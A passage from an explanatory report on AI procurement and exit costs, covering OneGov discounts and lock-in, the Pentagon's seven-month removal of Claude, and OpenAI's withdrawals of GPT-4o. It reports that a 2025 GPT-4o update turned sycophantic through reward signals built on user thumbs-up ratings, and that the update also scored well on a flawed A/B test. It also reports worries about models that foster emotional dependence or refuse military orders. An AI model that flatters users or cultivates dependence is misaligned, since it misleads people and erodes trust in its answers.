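OpenAI's new deal came on 10 September and runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies pay half the normal price for tokens, the small units of text that the models read and write. The GSA (2026) announcement lists no access fee, minimum order or commitment to spend. OpenAI also waived a fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, and opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which brings the number of eligible people to about 23 million.

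Twenty days before Google's and Anthropic's offers expired, FedScoop found no announced renewal of either. Anthropic's case is a poor test of pricing because the company was in a separate dispute over the military's use of Claude.

GSA's announcement gives total savings but no agency's bill, so the effect of the new price on budgets remains unclear. Each question to ChatGPT now adds to an agency's bill, which it did not under the one-dollar deals. If an agency's use grew fourfold during the one-dollar year, it will pay twice as much at half price as its original use would have cost at full price. AI agents that work through long tasks by themselves can raise use much faster than staff typing questions. Because the discount is a percentage, agencies will also pay more if the normal price rises.

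Still, these terms are better than many people expected. An agency with no minimum spend can stop on any day without breaking a contract. The remaining obstacle to leaving is the agency's own reliance on the product, which grew while the product was nearly free.

### Buying in, habit and lost bargaining power

In a March 2026 paper on the OneGov prices, Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement specialist at George Washington University, warned that a nominal price makes a deal look exciting and low-risk, while the real costs "arrive later", according to FedScoop. These include the expense of running the system for years, dependence on it in daily work and a weaker position in the next negotiation.

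US procurement rules warn against *buying-in*, which means offering a price below cost and expecting to recover the loss later through changes to the contract or overpriced follow-on work. Tillipman cited this warning and argued that the steep discounts had already reduced the government's leverage.

A free first year can be a bad bargain if switching suppliers afterwards would cost more than the agency saved. Suppose two equally good AI tools normally cost an agency $60,000 a year each, and one supplier gives away the first year. By the end of that year, moving to the rival would cost the agency $50,000 in retraining and lost work. Two years of the rival would then cost $170,000 in total, so the first supplier can charge up to $85,000 a year and keep the customer. Even at that price, the agency would pay $10,000 less over three years than at the normal price, because switching would cost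 less than the $60,000 it saved in the first year.

Now suppose that during the free year the agency connected the tool to so many tasks that leaving would cost $120,000. The supplier can then charge $120,000 a year, which raises the three-year bill to $240,000. In this example, the free year pays off only if the exit cost it creates stays below the $60,000 it saved. Negotiating the later price before starting protects the agency in both cases, which is why Tillipman urged agencies to secure terms early and "build the capacity to walk away".

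The lock-in Tillipman described is a matter of habit, because people who have arranged their projects and ways of working around one assistant find it a nuisance to switch. Tillipman did not claim that the deals tie agencies to one product technically. At a webinar in August, Tillipman admitted to feeling this reluctance to switch about a Claude account. The same habit may make it hard to withdraw AI altogether. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If an agency stops paying for a tool, some staff may carry on with private accounts, which would create a security risk (see X).

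However, a clerk who likes one assistant can learn another in days or weeks, which is much easier than rebuilding a hospital's scheduling system. Habit makes switching hard mainly when it leads to other changes, such as an agency letting experienced staff go because the assistant does their work, or writing its procedures around one supplier's features. Tillipman's argument is therefore stronger for agencies that accepted help with integration than for those that only gave staff a chat assistant.

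The US government had already accepted a similar offer from Microsoft. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) recalls that Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and a "free" security upgrade for government customers, and draws the lesson that there is no such thing as a free lunch. Former Microsoft employees had earlier told ProPublica, where Dudley works, that once agencies installed the upgrade, switching to a competitor would be difficult and costly.

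The precedent is stronger evidence for Tillipman's view of the supplier's motive than for Tillipman's view of the outcome. Employees can describe what a company hoped to gain, but only contract records can show how many agencies kept paying for the upgrade and whether they paid too much. The agencies also had a serious security problem, and refusing the help would have had drawbacks too.

### GSA's case for cheap trials

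GSA presents OneGov as a protection against hasty commitments. Laura Stanton, an acting commissioner at GSA, said in the September announcement that agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". In Collingridge's terms, the programme lets agencies learn about a technology while the decision is still easy to change. An agency takes a far bigger risk by signing a five-year contract based on a sales presentation than by paying $1 to try the product for a year. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, told the August conference that OneGov had been tremendous for proving value.

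A trial protects an agency only if the agency uses it to make a decision. That requires a measurement from before the trial, a date for the decision and a real possibility of stopping. In its announcements, GSA stresses speed and the number of people reached, which suit a rollout better than an experiment. At the same conference, Anil Chaudhry of the Transportation Department encouraged officials to take "an educated risk that we can walk back". Whether agencies can do that depends on whether they kept the necessary staff, skills and procedures.

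GSA's second defence, competition, is stronger. The NHS relied on one company from the beginning, whereas federal agencies could get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other products at almost no cost. An agency that tries several has an alternative when it negotiates, which limits what any supplier can charge. Smeltzer reported that some agencies had used the OneGov offers to negotiate their own contracts elsewhere. OpenAI's terms, with no minimum and a 50% discount, are roughly what one would expect from a supplier that knows its customers can leave. The protection is weaker if each agency adopted only one product, or if all but one of the cheap offers lapse.

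Competition also doesn't help an agency that ought to stop using AI for some task. Three suppliers bidding to draft its letters will keep the price down, but none of them will tell the agency that its old method was better.

GSA's published savings are the least convincing part of its case. By GSA's count, OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion, of which about $1.4 billion comes from the AI deals. That is around $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access, whether or not they use the tools. GSA doesn't explain in its announcement what it measured the savings against, and the total depends on that baseline. If an agency would have bought 1,000 licences at $15 a month but instead gave the free product to 10,000 people, it saved $180,000 a year. Multiplying the price by all 10,000 accounts gives $1.8 million, most of which the agency would never have spent.

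Even an accurate figure would measure only the discount, not the time spent checking the tools' output or any work the tools made faster. A saving that depends on a promotional price ends with the promotion, so it cannot justify renewal.

### Telling lock-in from satisfied renewal

A high renewal rate would reveal little about whether agencies are satisfied or locked in, because they would renew in either case. Telling the two apart requires finding out whether a better alternative exists at the renewal price and, if so, how much switching to it would cost.

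Agencies could estimate the first part with a blind comparison. Staff would give the same few hundred real tasks to the current tool and its rivals, and do some without AI. Reviewers who don't know the source of each answer would judge its quality, while someone else records the cost and the time spent on checking. If the current tool wins, habit is not the reason for renewing. If a rival wins clearly and the agency renews anyway, it should have to estimate the cost of switching. A low estimate would point to escalation or inertia rather than lock-in.

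When a supplier charges existing customers more than new ones for the same product and volume, the reason is probably that existing customers find it hard to leave. To allow this comparison, GSA would have to publish what each agency pays and uses, not just a total discount. The NHS would have to separate the price of Foundry from the growing amount of work the software does.

OpenAI's new terms provide another test of dependence. From 1 October 2026, agencies went from paying nothing for each extra use to paying half price. A sharp fall in use would indicate that many people used the product because it was free and could do without it. Steady use would be harder to interpret, because people may value the product highly or may no longer have another way to do the work. GSA could learn more from future offers by randomly giving some agencies three free months and others twelve. If the agencies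 with the longer trial later accept higher prices, even though blind comparisons show no greater benefit, the extra nine months probably made them more dependent on the supplier.

The most direct way to learn how hard it is to leave Foundry is to try it on a small scale. Before its new tender closes, NHS England could move one product at a few hospitals to another platform and record the weeks of work, the cost and any disruption to patients. The trial would cost money and some hospitals would dislike it, but ministers would have these measurements before the extension runs out in March 2029.

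## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Moving one product at a few hospitals would give the NHS an estimate of its exit cost. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, unintentionally ran a much larger test in 2026 when it ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within about six months. Organisations seldom remove a system that works and that its users like, so they usually have to guess their exit cost. In this case, officials and contractors publicly forecast how long removal would take, and the outcome is known to within a few weeks.

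### The only model on classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's security checks for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Vetting for Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

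Claude reached military users through other companies' platforms. Palantir, the company behind the NHS platform, hosted it on secure networks and built it into the Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps choose targets. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. That July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to use AI in more of its work. Anthropic joined OneGov in August.

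Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called Anthropic "deeply embedded" and said rival companies had been less aggressive about sending their own engineers to work alongside customers (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, the first product adopted had gained an advantage that grew with use. In February 2026 an official admitted to Axios that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly, because other companies' models "are just behind" in specialised government work (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

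Claude's role was fairly modest. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude ran on top of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It summarised information and had no connection to weapons. In theory, this is about the easiest kind of AI system to remove.

The department was relying on two assumptions. One was that a single supplier would be enough, at least for classified work. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work by more than three million people. The portal started with Google's Gemini, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow. But on classified networks, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be in use.

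The other assumption was that the two sides would keep agreeing on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic's terms for the department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department granted the clearance and signed the $200 million agreement with those limits in place, and the District Court found no sign that the department had regarded them as a security risk. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. As long as nobody wanted to use Claude for those purposes, the disagreement had no practical effect and was easy to overlook.

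### The order to leave

In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for the first, and thought existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the law and the military, not a supplier, should decide how it uses software it has bought.

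The first assumption failed in January 2026, before the talks broke down. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael took it as a warning that the software might refuse to work in the next conflict, and told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had no other model to use.

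On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude companies whose products could expose it to spying or sabotage. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, as quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That set a deadline of 2 September.

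Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. On 27 August the same court ruled in its final judgment that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and that the designation had no adequate basis. But the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation during a war, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

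Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks, since the California court stressed that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

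### What slowed the removal

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple. Nearly all the delay came from what people had built around Claude and from the rules for approving a replacement.

Security approval was the obstacle that outsiders feared most. Any replacement has to pass strict reviews before it runs on a classified system, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. According to the same report, carried by Air Force Times, a second obstacle was that people had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts (written instructions for a model) and workflows (chains of automated tasks). Instructions tuned to one model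 may work badly with another, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven as well as replace the model. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

This work resembles the licensing department's problem, where the software is cheap to replace but the connections are expensive. It is also a cost that a purchase contract would not list. Staff write prompts for their own convenience, a few at a time, and probably nobody approves each one as a commitment to a supplier. By the time of the order, some managers may not have known how many prompts their teams relied on. The Pentagon had to tell its contractors to determine and report how much they depended on Anthropic.

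Users' habits were a third difficulty in replacing Claude. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that after the switch they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Counting the systems moved doesn't measure this risk, which is greatest just after a switch and falls mainly on the most skilled users, who had adapted most closely to Claude.

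Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

Delaying can make sense for a team even when it is bad for the department. Suppose moving a workflow to another model takes ten days of work, moving it back takes another ten, and the team sees a 40% chance of a settlement, after which it would want Claude back. If the team moves at once, it does ten days of work and has a 40% chance of doing ten more, for an average of fourteen. If it waits, it does the ten days of work only if no settlement comes, for an average of six. Waiting therefore means less work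 on average, unless a last-minute rush would more than double the work of moving.

Expecting a settlement was also reasonable. Right after the blacklisting, the department kept negotiating with Anthropic and wrote "we are very close here", according to the District Court. So the staff who waited may have made an honest forecast that turned out wrong, which would be justified persistence and not escalation. But some of them were building new workflows on Claude in the meantime, and each one added to the work the department had to do to remove it.

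### Forecasts and results

The war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, made it harder for the Pentagon to stop using Claude quickly. Capital Brief reported in March that the military was using Claude, through Maven, to help rank targets there. That month Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

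By 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He told reporters that the work in Maven and other Palantir software had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) dates the BBC's report to 5 October and attributes the missed deadline to the number of systems that contained Claude.

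| Forecast or report | Time after the order of 6 March |
|---|---|
| Deadline in the order | 180 days |
| Saunders's forecast for certifying a replacement | 12 to 18 months |
| Michael's estimate that about 90% had moved | 188 days |
| Michael's target for the remainder | 208 days |
| BBC report that use had ended | 213 days |

Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). That is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that all the Maven work had moved months earlier, because the military had used Claude in Iran through Maven. No public evidence settles which account is right. Michael had reason to present the exit as nearly finished, and the BBC's sources were anonymous.

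On either account, the department finished in about seven months, a month past its own deadline but well under the 12-month low end of Saunders's range. A forecast like this can by itself stop an organisation from leaving a supplier, because a manager who expects the move to take 18 months might never start it, and would then describe the organisation as locked in.

Saunders's estimate may not fit the Pentagon's case, however. He was describing the replacement of a whole system, while much of the Pentagon's work involved only changing the model inside a system it kept. His upper figure also equals the 18 months that Anthropic's own vetting took, which would be a natural guess if rivals had to start from nothing, but they did not. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the formal blacklisting, and the department also brought in xAI.

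The department also controlled the slowest step, which was software approval. A hospital or a city office cannot speed up a regulator, but the Pentagon sets its own approval rules and can move one application to the front of the queue. It is unclear whether the Pentagon sped up approval by working faster or by checking less. If it checked less, it made leaving easier partly by accepting a risk of errors that may show up later.

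Michael's 90% could be a share of systems, users or tasks, and the last tenth could contain the most difficult work. Software projects often stay 90% complete for a long time, as Keil and colleagues found, though this one took only 25 more days if the department's October statement is accurate. The figure may also include work where Claude was removed but no other AI replaced it. One official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel.

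Rapid progress in AI also helped the department. In February one of its own officials thought rival models were behind. In September Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. Reuters' sources had been much less impressed, and one contractor complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither was neutral, since Michael was defending his own policy and the sources were losing a tool they had just learned to use. But their comments were months apart, and a gap between models can close in that time. The value of the alternative, L, may have risen while the department was still switching to it.

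### Exit cost without a failed product

Poor performance was not why the Pentagon removed Claude. Apart from the dispute over restrictions, Anthropic's government customers had given it only positive feedback on how Claude performed. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden from its users, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

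For the department, S had fallen because Claude came with conditions and because the department feared that the software might one day refuse an order. How much that fear should count depends on what one thinks of the conditions. Blind comparisons would help a civilian agency choose between assistants, but they could not settle this question. Someone who agrees with Anthropic would say that the department accepted a large exit cost for a freedom it should not have, while someone who agrees with Hegseth would say that the freedom justified almost any exit cost.

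This makes the case a poor test of escalation. Keeping Claude would not have been escalation, and dropping it does not show that the department overcame a bias. Field studies of banks and takeovers suggest a change of leadership as a possible explanation, but that explains little here because Hegseth's team inherited Claude's first approval from the previous administration and then signed the $200 million agreement itself.

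The exit also doesn't prove that the department was never locked in, because an order can force people to leave at a loss. Officials have reported the loss in days, not in dollars or work, so outsiders can't compare it with the gain. X includes Palantir's rebuilding, the hours in Excel and the agents that developers abandoned, all of which Michael's 90% leaves out.

The way the department left probably added to the disruption as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier if it wanted one. A planned handover would have given users time to run two models side by side, and contractors with no military use for Claude would not have had to worry about their business with Anthropic. The department chose the designation instead, which led to two lawsuits and gave its staff a reason to hope that a judge or a settlement would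 reverse the decision.

A friendly phase-out might have lasted much longer, because staff who delayed under a presidential order would probably not have hurried for a polite request. Seven months is therefore best read as the time a powerful customer needs when it has set a firm deadline, has rival suppliers eager to take over and will accept disruption. An ordinary agency has less power over suppliers and approvals, but it also seldom has to move software on classified networks during a war.

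### From one supplier to several

Michael said in September that it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". Even without the dispute over terms, that model might have fallen behind its competitors, and the leader in AI changes from month to month. He had said on a podcast in March that he wanted all the main companies on the same terms, because "I need redundancy".

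On 31 August the department made ChatGPT and Grok available alongside Gemini on GenAI.mil for sensitive but unclassified work. An official promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

If one supplier withdraws, a department with several approved models can switch to another without waiting for security checks, which Saunders thought would be the slowest part of switching. The rest of the work remains unless people already use more than one model. A team that builds all its workflows on ChatGPT depends on ChatGPT, even if Grok is also available. If each team picks a favourite, the department will still be better off than if it relied on a single model, because a failure would affect only some teams at once. But using several models takes more effort, because people have to learn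 the typical mistakes of each.

Access to a model is also less useful than it seems without the surrounding tools. One official told Vincent that a private Claude subscription could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the AI to an inbox, not about the models there. Other users may have had more freedom, since the GenAI.mil task force was training sailors to build AI agents in July. Such agents and connections make an AI system far more useful, but in Claude's case they took months to undo. The department can make models easier to replace by having staff keep workflows in a form that other models can use, or through contract terms on replacing a model, but deeply integrated AI will still be harder to remove than a chat window.

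Having three models protects the Pentagon if one company's servers fail or its technology falls behind, but it protects least against a repeat of the dispute with Anthropic. The department now wants identical terms from every company, so a use that one finds unacceptable may trouble the others too. If several object to the same order, the department could lose them all at once. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. One of OpenAI's senior robotics engineers resigned over the same two issues that had divided Anthropic and the department.

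## GPT-4o: a model its maker found hard to withdraw

The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude because its staff and contractors had built so much around it. OpenAI faced no such technical obstacle with GPT-4o, because it owned the model, ran it as part of ChatGPT and could move users to a different model at any time. It moved them in August 2025, and one day later promised to bring GPT-4o back.

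OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's records that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI withdrew the model, or a version of it, three times.

| What OpenAI withdrew | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: a four-day-old update to GPT-4o | None | The previous version was back within about a day |
| August 2025: GPT-4o itself, when GPT-5 launched | None | OpenAI restored it for paying users |
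| February 2026: GPT-4o again | 15 days, or 64 for some business uses | OpenAI did not restore it |

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers with several *reward signals* and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover such things as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts.

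Invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5, although nobody at the company wanted flattery.

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, including most of those about behaviour, and in an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared the reactions. But some of the in-house experts who try out each model reported that this one felt "slightly off". OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and its release process had no test for it, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than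 to the experts' concerns and released the update.

The A/B test results deserved less trust than they got, because thumbs-ups were among the test's measures and training had already rewarded the model for earning them. A flattering model was likely to do well on both.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

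OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned to give its expert testers more influence, and promised to announce even subtle changes. None of these measures covered how to withdraw a model.

The rollback was easy partly because the update was so new that few people could have come to rely on it. The rollback also gave users back a model they already knew.

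### A better model that some users did not want

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that users got no transition period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Programmers could still use the older models through OpenAI's API, the service that connects its models to other software.

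In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Heath asked Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, whether OpenAI had withdrawn the old models to save money. Turley replied that the aim was to make ChatGPT simpler, because ordinary users found it confusing to choose between models. OpenAI had kept the old models on its $200-a-month plan, where it expected demanding users to be, but had not realised how many such users were on cheaper plans.

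Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that OpenAI had also assumed just about everyone would be happy with an upgrade. The company's forecast about the technology was largely right, and Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly superior at coding, creative writing and other tasks, but OpenAI was wrong about how users would behave. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

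A technical fault made the first reactions worse. GPT-5 was supposed to pick a suitable model for each question, but this feature malfunctioned on launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). Some early complaints therefore compared GPT-4o with a malfunctioning GPT-5.

On 8 August Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. Four days later it was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back.

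Some users had announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. But Turley told Heath that overall usage was growing well, and that OpenAI had reversed its decision because the figures might not show how the most committed users felt. In both April and August, then, the averages looked good despite a serious problem. OpenAI could have tested the removal as it tests launches, by first withdrawing GPT-4o from a small random group of paying users and reading what they wrote.

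### Easy to switch off, hard to give up

*Technical reversibility* is how easily an operator can replace a system or bring back an old one, and *social reversibility* is how easily its users can adjust. OpenAI had almost complete technical reversibility, but it had overestimated social reversibility.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o in the week or so after the removal. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work. These users had learned its quirks, refined their prompts and built routines around its answers. One of them called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27% of the posts expressed a personal attachment. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

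Such people could not recover the months they had spent getting to know GPT-4o, whether or not they switched. If they moved to GPT-5, they would need time to learn its habits, and they would lose a companion that no retraining could replace. Government staff who get used to one assistant face a milder version of the same problem.

Users bore most of this burden, not OpenAI. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. If 1% of them had each lost two hours adjusting to GPT-5, they would have lost 14 million hours in total, none of which would have appeared in OpenAI's accounts. The company had to deal with the burden only once people protested or cancelled.

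Lai's posts came from 381 accounts using a protest hashtag, so they cannot show how common such attachment was. Altman told reporters that only "a very small percentage" of people had intense relationships with a model. He may well be right, but even 0.1% of 700 million is 700,000 people.

Lai also argues that having the choice taken away turned private disappointment into a campaign for users' rights. The evidence for this is thin. Only 31 posts used words such as "forced" or "imposed", and 16 of them (about 52%) also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the rest. The 41 posts that described the lost choice in milder terms mentioned rights no more often than other posts did. People who write "forced" may also be more inclined to write about rights, whatever caused their anger.

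### Dependence or a reasonable preference?

OpenAI had safety reasons to withdraw GPT-4o. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, it acknowledged in a post that Willison quotes that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It later listed less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, as Wu notes. Some people who found GPT-5 cold may therefore have been objecting to a safety improvement.

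*Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, protest is a poor guide to whether a model should stay, because the models that encourage the most dependence will also be the hardest to withdraw. The April update is another reason for caution, since the users who tried it also seemed to like it. On this view, OpenAI gave in to a problem it had helped create. Turley said that when people called ChatGPT their only and best friend, it did not feel like something he had wanted to build.

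But many users had ordinary reasons for preferring GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 31% the style or quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two reasons. The percentages are approximate because Wu used another AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts.

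One Reddit user, paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), found GPT-5 a worse tool than GPT-4o, which the user had relied on for sharp criticism of fiction, because GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story it had not. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies should favour user control, partly because users have little reason to trust a company to choose a model for them when it can save money by picking a cheaper one. Attachment to a model is also not unhealthy in itself. One expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) found it unsurprising, since people also form strong feelings for objects such as cars and houses.

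Either view gives good reason to bring GPT-4o back for a while. Willison cites the academic Casey Fiesler's point that people who already rely on a model for life advice could be hurt by losing it without warning, even if the model should have been more careful from the start. A gradual withdrawal would be kinder to them and give the fiction writer time to find another tool. The disagreement is about how long the model should stay and on what terms. Concern about dependence is hard to reconcile with restoring GPT-4o to every paying user's menu by default, when OpenAI could have left it behind a setting for those who asked.

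In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. This compromise addressed the riskiest conversations without removing GPT-4o, but it took away some of the choice that OpenAI had just restored, and Wu found that it became a new source of protest.

OpenAI was trying to retire GPT-4o, not defending a past decision to keep it, so restoring the model was not escalation of commitment. The failed decision was the removal, which the company mostly reversed within days and admitted was a mistake. Australian ministers had much more to lose by admitting that Robodebt was wrong, and took years to do so.

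### The retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time the company had prepared. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more personality, better support for creative work, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task (OpenAI, 2026).

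These steps made GPT-4o easier to withdraw, but fifteen days is a short time to call "plenty of notice". When GPT-5.1 arrived in November 2025, OpenAI kept GPT-5 available for three months so that people could "transition at your own pace", according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. GPT-4o had the most devoted users, but it also got less notice than o3 and GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI gave 90 and 30 days' notice in May 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

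The 0.1% figure also needs careful reading, since it means 100,000 people choosing GPT-4o for every 100 million using ChatGPT on a given day. If OpenAI counted all its users, most of them may have been on the free version and unable to choose the model. Users who could easily switch to another model had probably already done so, leaving those who would find it hardest. In August Altman had said that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support GPT-4o, but he did not say how low usage would have to fall before the company withdrew it, so users could not plan around a known threshold.

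OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, one of the replacements, from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had switched to it had to switch again. The API was only a partial alternative. Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o, and that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

The preparation did not prevent a protest. #keep4o posts reached their highest level of the whole period around the February retirement, then gradually declined. By February the campaign had been able to organise for six months, so the peak doesn't prove that more people were upset than in August.

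The later decline is just as hard to interpret. People may have adapted, moved to a competitor or given up complaining, and only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Post counts also can't show whether the people most attached to GPT-4o ended up lonelier, healthier or much the same. Researchers could have learned more by interviewing daily users before the retirement and again some months later, but fifteen days' notice left little time to arrange the first interviews.

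## Pauses and capability thresholds at frontier developers

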